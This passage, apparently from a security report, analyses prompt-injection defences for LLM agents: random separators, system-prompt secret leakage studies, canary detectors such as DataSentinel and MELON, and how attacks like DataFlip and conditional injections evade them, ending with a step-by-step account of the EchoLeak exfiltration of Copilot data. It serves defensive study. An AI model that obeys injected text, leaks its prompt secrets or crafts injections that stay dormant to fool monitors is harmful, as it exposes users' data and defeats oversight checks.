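| Instruction split into pieces | 30 | 26 | 4 |
| Several techniques combined | 30 | 12 | 6 |
| Request for two separate answers | 30 | 4 | 0 |
| Plain instruction | 30 | 3 | 2 |
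| Role play | 30 | 3 | 0 |
| Request to repeat the separators | 30 | 2 | 0 |
| Imitation of the separators | 30 | 0 | 0 |

The other seven texts never succeeded with either version, although one of them appears to be a harmless control. Small differences mean little with only 30 attempts, and Dorzhiev and Liu treat the fall from 12 to 6 as provisional. The falls from 88 to 38 and from 26 to 4 are too large to be chance.

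It is much less clear whether unpredictability caused the improvement. No separator leaked in any of the runs with the first two texts, and those texts were fixed in advance, so the attackers could not have adjusted them to a particular pair. The fresh pairs also look different from many in the pool. All are long and contain an explicit BEGIN or END, the features Wang and colleagues had found most effective. A better marker, even one that never changed, could explain the improvement. Testing a single fixed pair in the new format would help settle this, but Dorzhiev and Liu compared only the two versions.

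The result also did not clearly carry over to a second model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash. There, the text with disguised spelling succeeded in 45 of 100 attempts with the fixed pool and 38 of 100 with fresh pairs, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Dorzhiev and Liu suggest that fresh pairs help more on models that are easier to attack, which is possible but hard to judge from two models and one text.

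The success rate measured for the fixed pool depends heavily on which attack texts are tested. Wang and colleagues had reported a success rate of 1.6 per cent for split instructions on the same Llama model, averaged over at least 100 texts. The later test used only one text of this type, and it succeeded in 26 of 30 attempts. An attacker needs only one text that works, and a low average across many texts can hide one that nearly always does.

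### What 38 per cent means over five attempts

At a success rate of 38 per cent, an attacker who can retry has good odds. If attempts were independent, an attacker who made five would have about a 91 per cent chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.62⁵). Allowing for the uncertainty in a sample of 100, that chance lies between about 82 and 96 per cent.

Independence is plausible within the experiment, where each run used a new pair and the model's replies varied, but it is doubtful in a real application. There, the system prompt, the user's request and the rest of the context may determine whether a given text works, and they may stay the same between attempts. Some applications would then follow the text nearly every time and others almost never, so five copies sent to one target could all fail. The real chance against a particular target could then be far below 91 per cent. It could also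 be higher, because an attacker who sees a text fail can rewrite it.

If an attacker finds a wording that works on the model, changing the separators does not stop it from working.

### Why a marker is weaker than an instruction key

Instruction set randomisation (ISR) looks like the closest parallel in ordinary software, since it also marks trusted content with a secret that outsiders lack. The difference is that decoding under ISR turns content not marked with the secret into nonsense.

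A language model has no such decoding step. It can read marked, unmarked and wrongly marked text equally well, and developers can only use the system prompt to instruct it to treat them differently. For example, the 38 successful attacks against 96-bit markers did not require the attacker to know the markers. Role confusion, which Ye and colleagues measured, could explain why. If a model judges who is speaking mainly by how the text sounds, a marker at each end of a long passage may have little influence on how the model treats the words in between.

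Failed attacks are also easier to notice with ISR, because they usually cause a crash. When an injection fails, the agent usually carries on with its task and produces an ordinary summary, so the developer needs a separate check to detect the attempt.

Markers also have a weakness similar to ISR's weakness against code reuse. An attacker can mislead an agent without giving it any instruction, for example by planting a false account number in an invoice. The model may treat the invoice only as data, as the markers require, and still pay the wrong person.

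Random separators do not match ISR because they leave the model able to act on instructions that lack the key.

### Keys the model respects and keys that code verifies

Some proposals go further than separators and encrypt or sign the trusted part of a prompt. A digital signature is a value calculated from a message and a secret key, so altering the message without the key makes the signature invalid. Encryption makes the message unreadable without the key. Both are very strong in ordinary software, but how much they protect an agent depends on what does the checking.

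A system prompt can tell the model to follow only commands that carry a certain code word or signature. But the model processes a signature as ordinary text and does not run the calculation that would verify it, so an attacker may be able to write text that makes the model accept a false signature or follow a command without one. Such a scheme has the same weakness as a random separator, however long the key is, and only makes attacks harder.

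The program around the model can check the signature instead. For example, it might refuse to send an email unless a signed record from the user permits that recipient. The key stays outside the prompt, so the model cannot disclose it, and persuading the model does not make an invalid record valid. Such a check can be a hard barrier for the actions it covers.

A valid signature proves only who issued a message and that nobody has changed it. A signed email from a colleague can still contain hostile text if someone has taken over the colleague's account. A signature on the user's request also does not cover the agent's later actions. After the model has read a signed request and an unsigned web page, its next tool call may reflect either of them. The program therefore needs a separate rule that connects each permitted action to the request.

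Separators can also benefit from checks in code. A program can search incoming text for the current markers and the model's reply for leaked ones. Dorzhiev and Liu's software includes a function that searches the reply and reports which of the two markers appeared.

### How well models keep secrets in their context

A model has to see a separator to use it, so it can also repeat it. When Dorzhiev and Liu asked Llama to repeat the separators, it did so in all 30 attempts with the fixed pool and all 30 with a new pair for each request. Text that imitated separators led the model to disclose a real one in 14 of 30 attempts with the fixed pool and none with new pairs. Using a new pair for each request limits how long a leaked separator is useful, but does not prevent the leak.

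Two larger studies of secrets in system prompts suggest that this is a general problem. In *Evaluation and Hardening of LLM System Instructions Against Extraction via Encoding Attacks*, Sahu, Samanta and Soosahabi (2026) wrote 80 system prompts containing sensitive details such as access keys, and kept the 46 that the models consistently refused to reveal on direct request. They then asked seven models to print these prompts in various formats and used another model to judge whether any content had leaked, including fragments and paraphrases.

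Formats normally used for configuration files were the most effective. GPT-4.1-mini leaked 96 per cent of the prompts in YAML, one such format, compared with 9 per cent in Base64 and 7 per cent in Morse code. Gemini-2.5-flash leaked 61 per cent in YAML. Sahu and colleagues think the models treat such a request as routine formatting rather than as a request for the secret. The models tested were small or older. The rates reported for three of them fit a set of 29 to 34 prompts better than the stated 46.

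Rewriting the system prompts with more explicit rules reduced leaks by different amounts across models. YAML leaks fell from 61 to 4 per cent on Gemini-2.5-flash, but only from 96 to 63 per cent on GPT-4.1-mini and from 89 to 54 per cent on LLaMA-3-8B. Sahu and colleagues point out that random separators do not address this kind of leak, because the model can still read the whole system prompt.

The second study, *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets* (Zoppi Serpa, Rocha and Pedrini, 2026), covers many more models, including recent ones. In October 2026, it tested the 363 text models available through OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many developers' models. Each model received a random 16-character code and an order never to reveal it in any form. An AI agent, guided by a researcher, then tried to extract the code through ordinary chat messages. An attack counted as successful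 only if the exact code appeared in a reply.

The code leaked at least once from 296 of the 346 models that the team could test, or 86 per cent. The team could not test another 17 for technical reasons. A single request to translate the instructions into French was enough to make 116 models leak the code. The models that leaked it include Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.4, while the 50 that did not include GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. The last phase of the campaign involved about 2,700 conversations with 68 models and produced only one more success, so the newest models seem considerably harder to break in this way.

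These results show that a model can leak a secret, but they don't measure how often this happens. The attackers had no fixed number of attempts per model, and they stopped once a model had leaked the code. They also had an easier task because they could talk to the model directly and read its replies. Someone who plants text on a web page needs a way to get the separator out, such as a link that the agent opens.

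A model's refusals can reveal part of a secret code. Zoppi Serpa and colleagues asked three models to repeat lists of three-character strings, 20 times with a fragment of the code on the list and 20 times without it. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash refused ten times when the fragment was present and Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro refused eight times, but neither refused when it was absent. Gemini 3.8 Flash repeated every list. An attacker could therefore test guesses about part of the code on two of the three models by watching for refusals.

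This recreates the weakness of a canary that an attacker can test one byte at a time. A 16-character code of letters and digits has about 4.8 × 10²⁸ possible values, but only 238,328 three-character fragments are possible. Once the attacker has confirmed the first fragment, each further character has 62 candidates. The attacker would need to repeat each test because refusals are irregular, and the team did not recover a whole code this way. A new secret for every request would stop the attacker from combining answers from different requests.

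Drawing a new pair for every request may not be enough for an agent, because one user request can lead to hundreds of tool calls. If the program uses the same pair for the whole task, one web page could get the agent to disclose the pair and a later page could use it. A partial read primitive would then enable a partial write primitive. Drawing a new pair for each piece of untrusted text would prevent this.

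### Spotlighting against attackers who adapt

The tests of PPA used fixed attack texts, whereas *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) adapted its attacks to each of the twelve defences it tested, including the delimiter form of Spotlighting. The Spotlighting test used AgentDojo, a set of simulated workplace tasks in which an agent reads untrusted content and can call tools. An automated search rewrote each attack text in response to the agent's behaviour, with up to 800 queries per scenario.

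AgentDojo's fixed attack succeeded against Spotlighting as little as 1 per cent of the time, while the search succeeded more than 95 per cent of the time. These figures do not hold for every model.

| Model | Fixed attack, without → with Spotlighting | Search, without → with | Median queries to first success, without → with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% → 28% | 100% → 99% | 13 → 14 |
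| Llama-3.3-70B | 35% → 28% | 100% → 99% | 14 → 14 |
| MetaSecAlign 70B | 5% → 1% | 96% → 99% | 37 → 37 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0% → 0% | 75% → 47% | 58 → 73.5 |

The 1 per cent comes from MetaSecAlign, a version of Llama trained to resist prompt injection, which resisted 95 per cent of the fixed attacks even without Spotlighting. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, the markers stopped very few fixed attacks, and the searching attacker needed one extra query. The exception is GPT-5 Mini, where the search failed in more than half of the scenarios and the successful attacks took longer (the medians leave out the failures). Nasr and colleagues expect a larger budget to overcome this too, but they did not test it.

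Human attackers also got past Spotlighting in a public competition, where participants produced 265 successful attacks against it on a single task across six model settings. In four of the six settings, a larger share of submissions succeeded with Spotlighting than without it. The share rose from 29 to 44 per cent on Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, but fell from 11 to 3 per cent on Grok 4. This does not prove that the markers made any model weaker, because participants differed in skill and kept submitting shorter versions of texts that already worked.

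Nasr and colleagues saw no measurable difference between the types of attack that succeeded with and without prompt-based defences. In one common approach, the attacker presents the harmful action as a step the agent must complete before doing what the user asked. The attacker doesn't need to imitate or close a separator to do this.

### What marking still does against opportunistic attacks

An opportunistic attacker plants the same text in many places without testing it against any particular application. Random markers block the attacks of this kind that rely on closing a familiar bracket or copying a published separator, because the text has a negligible chance of matching a pair of markers that the program has just generated. Generating a fresh pair each time adds almost no overhead.

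The benefit against other ready-made texts varies. Fresh pairs cut the success of the split instruction from 26 in 30 to 4 in 30, but Spotlighting barely affected AgentDojo's fixed attack on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Results in Wang and colleagues' wording test ranged from 21 to 95 per cent, so the developer's choice of model and wording can matter more than the marker.

Marking can also complement a classifier that looks for injected instructions. Dorzhiev and Liu ran three open-source classifiers on their attack texts. Meta Prompt Guard missed 4 of 15, including the two on which fresh pairs had made the most difference. Protect AI's classifier missed one and flagged none of the 20 harmless inputs. The third caught all 15 but flagged 6 of the 20 harmless inputs.

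Random separators need no retraining and add little processing time, which Wang and colleagues measured at 0.06 milliseconds per request. In Dorzhiev and Liu's check of 100 harmless requests, the answers scored as well with separators as without. Markers can still make some models worse at longer tasks. With Spotlighting, the share of AgentDojo tasks that Llama-3.3-70B completed fell from 57 to 39 per cent, while Gemini 2.5 Pro did about as well as before.

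## Hidden canaries that test whether the model has been hijacked

Some defences let a model follow planted text and look for signs that it has done so, whereas a random separator is meant to stop the model from following the text at all. These defences rely on something the attacker doesn't know, such as a random string or a second run of the task under a different instruction. The two best-known versions missed almost no attacks in their designers' own tests, but later attacks got past both most of the time.

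### Known-answer detection

Known-answer detection checks untrusted text before the agent's main model acts on it. A program generates a random secret key and writes a prompt for a separate detector model. The prompt contains an instruction to repeat the key once and ignore everything that follows, and then the untrusted text. If the detector's reply contains the key, the program passes the text to the main model. Otherwise, the program assumes that the detector followed an instruction in the text and flags the text.

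Like a stack canary, the key signals an attack when it is lost. Seven random capital letters allow about eight billion keys, so an attacker has almost no chance of writing the right one into the text in advance.

*Formalizing and Benchmarking Prompt Injection Attacks and Defenses* (2023) compared five detectors and found the canary check the most effective. It missed injections that failed to override the detector's instruction, because the detector then returned the key as usual. The main model could still follow these injections, since it read the text in a different context. *DataSentinel* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2025) tested the use of a single injection-resistant model in both roles, against texts optimised to evade detection. The check missed 99 per cent of the texts with one such model and 95 per cent with another. Of the missed texts, 5 and 4 per cent respectively still made the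 main model carry out the attacker's task.

### Training a detector to follow planted text

DataSentinel instead trains the detector to be worse at resisting injection. A detector that follows almost any planted instruction will fail to repeat the key almost every time the input contains one. Training is a game between a simulated attacker and the detector, and each round has two steps.

1. The attacker's step keeps the detector fixed. An optimisation method searches for a string to put between harmless text and an injected instruction, so as to minimise L(key) + α × L(task). The first term is small if the detector still repeats the key, and the second is small if the main model carries out the injected task.
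2. The defender's step keeps the attack texts fixed. Training adjusts the detector to minimise β × L(key, clean text) − L(key, attack text), so that it repeats the key after clean text and loses it after an attack.

This is a minimax problem, in which each side optimises against the other's best move. Liu and colleagues set α and β to 1 and ran three rounds on 500 summarisation tasks. Training took about three hours on one graphics processor and cost $0.90 in rental fees. Each check then took 1.6 seconds, about a tenth of the main model's processing time.

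DataSentinel was tested on 35,700 contaminated texts from nine existing attacks, covering seven language tasks such as spam detection and grammar correction. It flagged at most 1 per cent of clean texts and missed at most 7 per cent of attacks for any combination of tasks. An untrained detector flagged 1 to 10 per cent of clean texts and missed up to 21 per cent of attacks with optimised wording.

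Liu and colleagues also designed three attacks to evade DataSentinel. DataSentinel missed at most 6 per cent of these, except when the user and the attacker both wanted sentiment analysis (judging whether a text is positive or negative). In that case it missed 87 per cent of the optimised attacks. An attacker in that position can sway the verdict through word choice alone, without planting an instruction.

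The low false-alarm rate may not carry over to agents. The clean texts came from sources such as text messages and news sentences, which probably contain few instructions. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that harmless instructions could trigger the detector, and agents encounter these all the time. Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025) point out in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* that an agent has to follow some of the instructions it finds, such as those in a tool's documentation, to do its job.

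### An attack that returns the key

The simulated attacker in DataSentinel's training was stronger than a real one in one respect, because it had the key. But it could change only the separating string, and its search produced gibberish, never a sentence about the test itself.

*How Not to Detect Prompt Injections with an LLM* (Choudhary, Anshumaan and colleagues, 2025) describes DataFlip, a handwritten attack that evades this kind of test. It exploits the fact that the key, the test instruction and the hostile text all share one prompt. The attacker doesn't know the key, but because it is in the detector's prompt, planted text can tell the detector to repeat it. DataFlip tells the model to return the key if the preceding text asks for one, and otherwise to carry out the attacker's task. The detector's prompt does ask for the key, so the detector returns it and passes the text as clean. The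 main model then receives the same text without that request and carries out the attacker's task.

Choudhary and colleagues divide the detector's misses into two kinds. With probability ε₁, the detector ignores the planted text and repeats the key as the defender asked. With probability ε₂, it follows the planted text. Against an ordinary attack, only ε₁ counts as a miss. Against an attack that asks for the key, both do:

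miss rate = ε₁ + ε₂

DataSentinel's training lowers ε₁ by raising ε₂. If the detector always follows one instruction or the other, ε₁ and ε₂ add up to 1 and every attack of this kind gets through.

A stack canary works because an overflow normally cannot read the value it overwrites. But if a model obeys text planted in its prompt, the attacker can use that text to read everything else in the prompt, including the canary. DataSentinel is exposed to this attack because it trains its detector to obey planted instructions.

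Choudhary and colleagues first tested the detector with 500 random keys. In 94.8 per cent of cases, it returned the key along with a word that confirmed it was following the planted text, not the defender's instruction. They then ran the full attack with 600 texts for each of seven injected tasks. DataSentinel caught between 1 and 13 per cent of the texts for six of the tasks. It caught 53.5 per cent for the seventh, summarisation, which was also the task used in its training.

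The detector gave the main model little protection. When the attacker wanted sentiment analysis from Claude 4 Sonnet, the attack scored 88.8 per cent on that task with DataSentinel in place and 93.8 per cent without it. (The score counts a text as zero if the detector catches it.)

The table compares the trained detector with the model it started from. Each range covers the seven tasks.

| Detector | False alarms | Misses, older attack | Misses, DataFlip |
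|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, untrained | 79–100% | 0.8–8.5% | 4.5–11.7% |
| Mistral-7B, trained by DataSentinel | 0–1% | 0% | 46.5–98.7% |

The untrained detector flagged nearly everything, so its low miss rates are weak evidence that training made the detector much worse against DataFlip. Liu and colleagues measured far fewer false alarms for their untrained detector, so the two set-ups must have differed. The more important result is in the bottom row, where a detector that caught every example of the older attack missed most examples of the new one.

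One of the attacks Liu and colleagues wrote also contained a condition, and DataSentinel caught every example. Their attack followed a harmless text, while DataFlip replaced the whole text and told the detector to stop once it had given the key. Either difference could explain why their attack failed, so its failure was weak evidence that conditional attacks in general would fail.

DataFlip relies on the attacker knowing how the defender words the test. Choudhary and colleagues argue, without testing it, that hiding the wording would not help for long, because a request to repeat a key will always differ from a real task and an attacker can write a condition that tells them apart. They also considered checking every slice of a text separately, so that the detector would receive the hostile instruction without its condition. But the number of slices grows quickly with the length of the text,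 and attackers could adapt to this defence too.

Removing conditional attacks would not be enough. Nasr and colleagues trained an attacking model by trial and error, with 32 sessions of five tries for each text. The main model was told to judge sentiment and the attacker wanted it to detect spam, or the reverse. The attack bypassed DataSentinel in every case and reached over 80 per cent accuracy on both of the attacker's tasks, about the same as without a defence. Guessing would score about 50 per cent, since both tasks have two possible answers. One successful text contained no condition about a key. It described spam detection as the main task and sentiment as a clue to the answer, which redefined the user's request without openly contradicting it.

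### MELON's second run

MELON looks for a hijacked agent by its actions. Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *MELON*, start from the assumption that a successful injection makes the agent's next action depend on the planted text and hardly at all on the user's request:

P(action | user's task, tool outputs) ≈ P(action | tool outputs)

In normal work, removing the user's task should make the same action much less likely. MELON tests this by running the agent twice.

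1. The agent works on the user's task and proposes a tool call.
2. Before the call runs, the program gives the same model all the tool outputs so far, with a neutral task in place of the user's. The neutral task is to summarise the content and carry out any instructions in it.
3. The program stores every tool call that the model makes in this second run.
4. It compares the proposed call with the stored ones, using a numerical measure of similarity in meaning. If any pair scores above 0.8, it stops the agent.

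Suppose a user asks for a summary of the week's appointments, and one calendar entry contains an instruction to email a password to a stranger. If the agent proposes that email in both runs, the request for a summary cannot be the reason, so MELON stops it. If the agent proposes the email only in the second run, the injection has not influenced the real task, and work continues. MELON keeps calls from earlier steps because the second run has no other work to do and often reaches the injected task first.

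Zhu and colleagues tested MELON on 629 cases from AgentDojo, using four fixed attack wordings. On GPT-4o, with each wording tried once per case, the average attack success rate fell from 16.06 to 0.24 per cent, and the rate for the most successful wording fell from 51 to 0.95 per cent.

The second run roughly doubles the cost of model calls. It also reduced the share of harmless tasks that GPT-4o completed from 80 to 68 per cent. MELON raised false alarms on nine of 97 harmless tasks (9.3 per cent). In all nine, the user had told the agent to carry out instructions from an outside source, such as a to-do list on a web page. Zhu and colleagues reasonably consider these cases real security risks, since anyone who can edit the page controls the agent. But the user did ask the agent to follow those instructions, and MELON cannot distinguish them from instructions planted by an attacker.

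It also checks only tool calls. Zhu and colleagues examined 66 attacks that got through, and 73 per cent of them worked through the agent's written reply, for example by persuading the user to make an expensive purchase.

The paper offers a mathematical guarantee for a version with many neutral tasks. The program averages the similarity scores from n second runs and raises an alarm if the average exceeds a threshold θ. If real attacks have an expected score μ above θ, the chance of missing one is at most:

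exp(−2n(μ − θ)²)

With 100 neutral tasks, an expected score of 0.7 and a threshold of 0.5, the formula gives about 0.03 per cent (the paper gives 0.018). The method requires 100 extra runs at each step, and the formula holds only if the runs err independently and real attacks score above the threshold on average. An attack that stays inactive during every neutral task breaks both conditions, and adding more runs doesn't help because they all miss it.

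### How attacks stay inactive in the second run

Nasr and colleagues attacked MELON on Llama-3.3-70B with the automated search they had used against Spotlighting. The search had no knowledge of the defence, yet it succeeded 76 per cent of the time. It found texts that led to the harmful call only when the agent was working on the user's real request. This is plausible for a text that presents the harmful action as a necessary step in that request, because the step has no purpose without the request.

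When the search was given full details of MELON, it soon found a conditional attack, which told any system that was only summarising the file to ignore the hostile instruction, and the success rate rose to 95 per cent. Human attackers produced another 69 successful injections against MELON, but this count does not show what share of attempts succeeded.

A defender could vary the neutral task. Zhu and colleagues tried sentiment analysis, grammar checking and translation, and the attack success rate for their strongest fixed wording stayed between 0.95 and 1.43 per cent. Choosing among such tasks at random would defeat a condition that mentions only summaries. However, an attacker can make the instruction depend on the user's request instead. Someone who plants text in a calendar entry can expect a question about meetings and make the instruction apply only to such questions, and a neutral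 task would not meet that condition. The attack that succeeded 76 per cent of the time didn't rely on knowing the neutral task.

### Planted strings, credentials and records

Other canaries detect leaked secrets rather than test the model. The simplest is a random string in the system prompt. A program searches each reply and each outgoing tool call for the string, and a match shows that part of the prompt has leaked.

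Ordinary code makes this comparison by searching for an exact string, so it finds every exact copy, and an attacker cannot change its result by persuading a model. Christodorescu and colleagues observe that a model-based check can be right 99 per cent of the time and still leave 1 per cent for attackers to exploit.

A hidden canary almost never raises an alarm by chance. If it is a string of 16 random letters and digits, the probability of an accidental match in a billion replies of 10,000 characters each is about 2 in 10¹⁶. False alarms come from legitimate copying, such as when a developer prints the system prompt while debugging.

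Missed leaks are a bigger problem, because a leaked fragment or paraphrase may not contain the canary string. An attacker can ask for a translation, or for only the useful part of the prompt.

*Enhancing Security in LLM Applications* (2025) compared three open-source tools, LLM Guard, Vigil and Rebuff, by running attacks that extract the system prompt from a document-chat application. The tools use different combinations of techniques, so their overall detection rates do not show how well the canary string works on its own.

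Defenders can also plant false data as canaries, such as an unused password in a configuration file or an invented customer in a database. The alarm can go off when the agent reads the item, when the item appears in an outgoing message, or when someone tries to log in with the password. The login alarm can catch a stolen password that was disguised to get past a string search, because the attacker must restore the password before using it.

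These decoys work best if no legitimate task touches them, which is harder to arrange for an agent than for an ordinary program. An agent that counts all customers will read the fake customer record, and an agent that looks for exposed passwords will find the fake password. Triggering the alarm only when an agent uses a decoy, rather than when it reads one, avoids most of these false alarms, but the alarm comes later.

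When attacks are rare, even a modest false-alarm rate can make most alarms false. Suppose an agent handles 10,000 tasks a day and attackers hijack ten of them. A detector that catches all ten but flags 9.3 per cent of harmless tasks, as MELON did, also raises about 930 false alarms, so about one alarm in 94 is real. A decoy that catches five of the ten and goes off in one harmless task per 10,000 raises six alarms, five of them real. The comparison is rough because MELON's false alarms all came from one kind of request and would be rarer where users seldom make it.

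### What an alarm has to trigger

By the time an agent reads a decoy record, the attacker has already inserted instructions into the prompt, got the model to follow them and found the data. The next tool call may send the data out a few seconds later, so an administrator who has to act on an alert will often be too late to stop the theft.

To break the chain, the program has to hold each outgoing call until the check has finished, and end the run if the canary appears. It should also revoke any access tokens (temporary credentials) that the agent could have disclosed. Someone also has to remove the planted text from the mailbox, document or long-term memory that holds it, because otherwise the attack may start again in the next conversation.

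Blocking a message that contains a canary protects data much better than reporting it afterwards. Suppose the canary detects nine thefts in ten, and the defender permanently shuts out any attacker it detects. If the program blocks the message as soon as the canary appears, even a persistent attacker has only a 10 per cent chance of getting any data. If the alarm only leads to a later investigation, the same attacker always gets the first batch, and the canary can prevent only later thefts.

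If every canary alarm shut down the whole service, an attacker could keep it offline by triggering alarms repeatedly. Ending only the affected run and quarantining the text that triggered the alarm does less damage.

### How an attacker avoids a canary

An attacker with a read primitive may be able to find a canary and leave it out of the stolen data. This is easiest when the alarm checks only outgoing messages, because the agent can then read many records without triggering it. The attacker can use planted instructions to make the agent send only the records that look genuine. An invented customer with no orders or correspondence is easy to recognise. A canary string in the system prompt is even easier to avoid once it has leaked, unless the program generates a new one for each session.

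If reading a decoy sets off the alarm, the attacker cannot inspect records safely and has to choose them in some other way. Suppose a share d of the records are decoys and the attacker takes m at random. The chance of touching at least one decoy is roughly:

1 − (1 − d)ᵐ

If 1 per cent of records are decoys, an attacker who takes 500 records has a 99 per cent chance of setting off the alarm. The chance falls to 63 per cent for 100 records, about 10 per cent for ten, and 1 per cent for one. Canaries are therefore much better at revealing bulk theft than the theft of a particular item. A partial read primitive that returns one record at a time may be all the attacker needs. Someone who already knows a real customer's name can ask for that record without touching a decoy.

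An attacker who only wants to change data may not need to read any secrets. For example, they could replace the account number on a genuine invoice without touching a decoy or revealing a planted string.

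## How EchoLeak passed several layers of protection in Microsoft 365 Copilot

An attacker who gets an agent to find sensitive data still needs a way to send it out. EchoLeak, a flaw in the workplace assistant Microsoft 365 Copilot, let an attacker extract data through the address of an image that the victim's browser loaded automatically. The attacker only had to send one email and wait for the victim to ask Copilot an ordinary question. Security researchers call this a zero-click attack because the victim does not have to follow a link or approve anything.

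### Discovery and repair

Aim Labs, the research department of Aim Security, found the flaw in January 2025 and reported it to Microsoft. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025), written by the head of Aim Labs, describes the attack in detail. According to a timeline compiled from public reports in *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), Microsoft had begun repairs by April and completed them on its own servers in May. Customers had nothing to install. Microsoft and Aim Labs disclosed the flaw on 11 June as CVE-2025-32711.

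Microsoft's advisory, which exploitDog's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) reproduces, lists the flaw as not exploited. Ravia reports that Microsoft confirmed no customers were affected, but does not explain how Microsoft established this.

Microsoft rated the flaw 9.3 out of 10 on the standard severity scale, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out that both records describe a flaw that an attacker can exploit over the network without an account or any action by the victim. Such scores do not measure how often an attack works.

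### From an email to an outside server

Before Copilot answers an employee's question, it searches the employee's mailbox, files, internal websites and Teams chats, and adds the most relevant passages to the prompt. This method is called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). An outsider who cannot query a company's Copilot can still email the employees who use it.

Microsoft used a classifier to catch planted instructions before they reached the model. Ravia's team got past it by writing the email as if the instructions were for the human recipient, without mentioning AI or Copilot. The classifier relied on injections looking like messages to a machine. Ravia blames a shortage of good training data, but more data may not solve the problem, because office email is full of requests, and a request that is harmless when a person reads it can be harmful when Copilot acts on it.

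Copilot's search step limits attacks, although it is not a security measure, because an email has no effect until Copilot retrieves it. Such search systems often represent each passage as a point in a mathematical space, with related texts close together. An email represented by a single point will match only a narrow range of questions.

Ravia's team designed the email to match many questions, a technique they call RAG spraying. They first tried adding random misspellings and measured the effect with a public OpenAI embedding model. The similarity between a text and its misspelled copy fell as low as 0.7, which was lower than the similarity between two unrelated phrases, one about greeting cards and the other about the philosophy of science. But the team did not know which embedding model Copilot used, so they chose a simpler method. They wrote one long email with sections on topics that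 employees often ask about, and repeated the instructions in each section. Copilot retrieved the email for questions on various subjects, although Ravia gives no success rate. Copilot's design assumed that a passage relevant to the question was also safe to place beside internal documents.

**Link removal.** The email's instructions led Copilot to write the most sensitive information from its prompt into a web address on the attacker's server. Opening that address would send the information to the server's log. Copilot's output filter removed external links to prevent this, but it recognised only the most common way of writing a link in Markdown, a notation for formatting text. Markdown also lets a writer put a label in the sentence and define its address further down. The filter missed links in this form, and the chat window still displayed them as working links.

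At this stage the victim would still have had to click a link. Ravia's team removed that step, and with it any protection from the victim's judgement about suspicious links, by having Copilot produce an image, which a browser fetches automatically. Markdown images can use the same kind of label as links, and the filter didn't catch those either.

A website can send the browser a content security policy, which lists the domains from which its pages may load material. Copilot's policy for images had 29 different entries, 11 of which covered every subdomain of a domain. The attacker's server was not on the list, so the browser refused to contact it.

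The team then searched the permitted domains for a service that would fetch an outside address on request. They found one in SharePoint, Microsoft's service for internal websites, where an attacker can set up a site like any other customer, but the victim had to accept an invitation to that site. A function in Teams also fetched outside addresses and required no invitation. The browser contacted Teams, as the policy allowed, and Teams contacted the attacker's server with the stolen information in the address. The policy relied on Microsoft domains not forwarding requests to outside servers.

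Copilot normally cites the documents behind an answer, which could have alerted the victim. The attacker wrote in the email that the recipient should not refer to it, supposedly for compliance reasons, and Copilot did not cite it. Reddy and Gujral note that the victim would have seen something like a broken image.

### What the attacker could read and send

Ravia calls the central weakness an "LLM scope violation", in which instructions from an untrusted source make the model use trusted data without the user's consent. This is another instance of the confused deputy problem. Ravia suggests checking for outside text that refers to information beyond itself. That check could catch crude attacks, but it could also flag a client's ordinary request for the latest project figures.

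The attack provided a partial read primitive. It could disclose anything in Copilot's prompt, including the chat history, retrieved documents, and the names of the user and the organisation. It could not reach data that Copilot could not retrieve for that user. The attacker also could not browse freely, because the victim's question largely determined what was in the prompt and the model selected what to treat as most sensitive.

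The outgoing channel was limited as well. Ravia calls it a "GET primitive", after the ordinary request a browser makes for a page or image. At first it reached only the permitted domains. The browser was loading an image, so it would not follow a redirect to another site or run any code it received. The Teams function allowed requests to any server, each carrying as much data as fits in a web address.

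An agent can leak data even through a much narrower channel. The Hacker News' *Researchers Reveal Reprompt Attack Allowing Single-Click Data Exfiltration From Microsoft Copilot* (2026) also describes ZombieAgent, an attack on ChatGPT that uses a list of ready-made web addresses, one for each of the 26 letters and ten digits and one for a space. The agent spells out the data by opening the matching addresses in order. With 37 addresses to choose from, each request carries about 5.2 bits of information, and a password of 16 lower-case letters and digits takes 16 requests. An agent that may open only complete addresses it has been given can therefore still leak data if the attacker supplied them.

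### How much depth the layers provided

EchoLeak had to get past the classifier, retrieval, the model's resistance, the output filter and the browser policy. Multiplying their miss rates would greatly overstate the protection they provided together.

The link and image filters both missed reference-style Markdown, which defines an address separately from the link or image that uses it, so a single discovery defeated both. The attacker phrased the instructions as an office request, which got them past the classifier while keeping them clear enough for the model to follow.

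The classifier, the output filter and the browser policy worked in different ways, so the researchers had to find a separate way past each, but they had to find each one only once. Anyone with access to a Copilot account can test an attack by sending email to their own mailbox, asking Copilot questions and watching what happens. They can also read the browser policy, because every user's browser receives it. An attacker can therefore rehearse most of the chain without contacting the victim.

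| Obstacle | What the attacker can find out in advance | What still depends on the victim |
|---|---|---|
| Injection classifier | Whether a particular wording passes | Little, if all customers have the same classifier |
| Retrieval | Which formats match many questions | The question and the competing documents |
| The model's resistance | Whether the model usually follows the text | The rest of the prompt |
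| Output filter | Which forms of link and image it misses | Almost nothing |
| Browser policy | The full list, and which services forward requests | Almost nothing |

The output filter and the browser policy apply fixed rules, so an attacker who finds a gap in either can exploit it nearly every time until Microsoft closes it. Finding the gap may take weeks, but after that the layer makes each attack no harder. In the earlier arithmetic, the attacker completes these steps once, before sending the first email, and doesn't have to repeat them for each victim.

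The attack's success still depends mostly on whether Copilot retrieves the email and follows its instructions. The attacker can improve the odds by emailing several people in the same company.

Neither Ravia nor Reddy and Gujral describe any layer that became stricter because another had failed. The classifier examined the incoming email, the filter examined the answer, and the browser examined the image's domain. An answer that draws on a stranger's email and puts internal data in a URL pointing to an outside server should look suspicious, but a defender can recognise this only by combining information from the separate checks.

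Reddy and Gujral recommend a temporary lockdown after unusual external requests and a pause after repeated blocked attempts. The pause would do little against a rehearsed attack, because the failed attempts happen in the attacker's own account. Microsoft would have to look for them across all its customers, including people testing Copilot for legitimate reasons.

### What a hard barrier on outgoing requests would have changed

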